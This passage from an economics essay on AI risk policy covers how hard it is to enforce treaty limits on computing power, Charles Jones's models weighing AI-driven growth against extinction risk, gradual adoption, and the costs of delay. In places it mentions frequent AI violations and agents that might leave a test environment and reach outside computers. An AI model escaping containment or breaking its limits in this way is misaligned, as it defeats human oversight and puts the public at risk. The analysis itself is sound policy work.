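The strictest limit would rule out the most dangerous models but would be the hardest to enforce, because someone could break it within days in a building that satellites might miss. The loosest limit would be fairly easy to enforce, but it would be adequate only if models just below it were safe.

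The breaking point also gets closer with time. As methods improve, a given ability requires less computing power, so a treaty has to keep lowering its limit to cover the same danger. If the requirement halved every year, an ability that takes 80,000 chips today would take 10,000 in three years. In the earlier comparison, a ban was attractive because its burden was fixed, but a ban on dangerous AI might become more burdensome every year or stop working.

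These estimates could be too high or too low. The figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a determined state might hide 100,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten don't consider what governments would do after finding a violation, although a treaty can't deter anyone if governments would do nothing.

### How much growth to give up

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighs economic growth from AI against the risk of human extinction. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Society decides how many years to use AI, then stops and keeps the gains. At today's incomes, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

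Another year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent risk to human life. A year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so the expected loss is 6 percent of consumption, less than the gain, and society should begin. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable to them compared with further consumption. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain. How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how fast extra dollars lose their value as people get richer.

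| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly danger were 2 percent instead of 1, society should never begin using AI, whichever value of γ is right. A small difference in the estimated danger can therefore change the recommendation from 40 years of use to a ban. The model leaves out any effort to make AI safer, and its 1 percent figure is an assumption.

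Jones also considers AI that helps people live longer. Even people with a high γ would accept much more danger from such AI, because it could lengthen their lives as well as end them. Someone who has 40 years left, could gain 40 more, and cares only about expected years of life would accept almost a 50 percent chance of immediate death. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk.

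In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its output to fight COVID-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of the population. He argues that spending at least 1 percent of annual output on reducing AI risk can be justified even if future generations count for nothing. As with Shulman and Thornley's package, the justification depends on the money reducing the risk, which is hard to show.

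Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman add learning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, sectors of the economy can adopt a new technology that raises productivity faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some sectors that adopted it can't switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe. The best policy is to adopt it gradually, typically slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because there is more to lose. Firms that don't bear all the damage adopt it too quickly. Taxing every sector at the same rate helps but generally isn't enough.

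The advice to hold back adoption while a few sectors go first is sensible for AI in medicine or banking, where a government can control which sectors adopt it. It is less useful when an agent can leave a test environment and reach anyone's computer, because holding back adoption doesn't contain that danger. And if a disaster is rare, a few years without one are poor grounds for confidence, as the 80 incidents suggest.

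### Strict limits and the cost of delay

The case for strict limits on frontier AI is that violations are already frequent, developers have been slow to notice some of them, and the penalties are small compared with the possible loss. If q, the chance that a violation causes a $10 trillion catastrophe, is one in 1,000, then 80 violations a year cause $800 billion of expected harm. That is more than twice the $366 billion of AI-related venture capital that California attracted in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If q is one in a million, the expected harm is $800 million, and tighter security would be a much better answer than a ban. We can't tell from the record so far which value of q is closer to the truth.

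The case against delay is that AI's benefits could be very large, and some of the losses from waiting would be permanent. Suppose a year's delay cost the United States 1 percent of its output, or $300 billion. To justify that cost, the delay would have to lower the chance of a $10 trillion loss by 3 percentage points, which is a large reduction for a single year. But if the catastrophe would kill every American, and each life is valued at $7 million, a reduction of about 0.013 percentage points, or one in 7,700, would be enough.

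Counting lives on both sides gives a similar answer. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it for a year would result in 6 million more deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. That is easy to believe for people who consider extinction from AI a serious possibility, but those who think the worst outcome is an expensive cyberattack will see very little benefit to weigh against the 6 million deaths.

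Both calculations assume that a delay reduces the danger instead of just postponing it. A year's delay would reduce the danger if developers learned to contain their agents in that time, but it might increase the danger if the most careful developers stopped and the others carried on.
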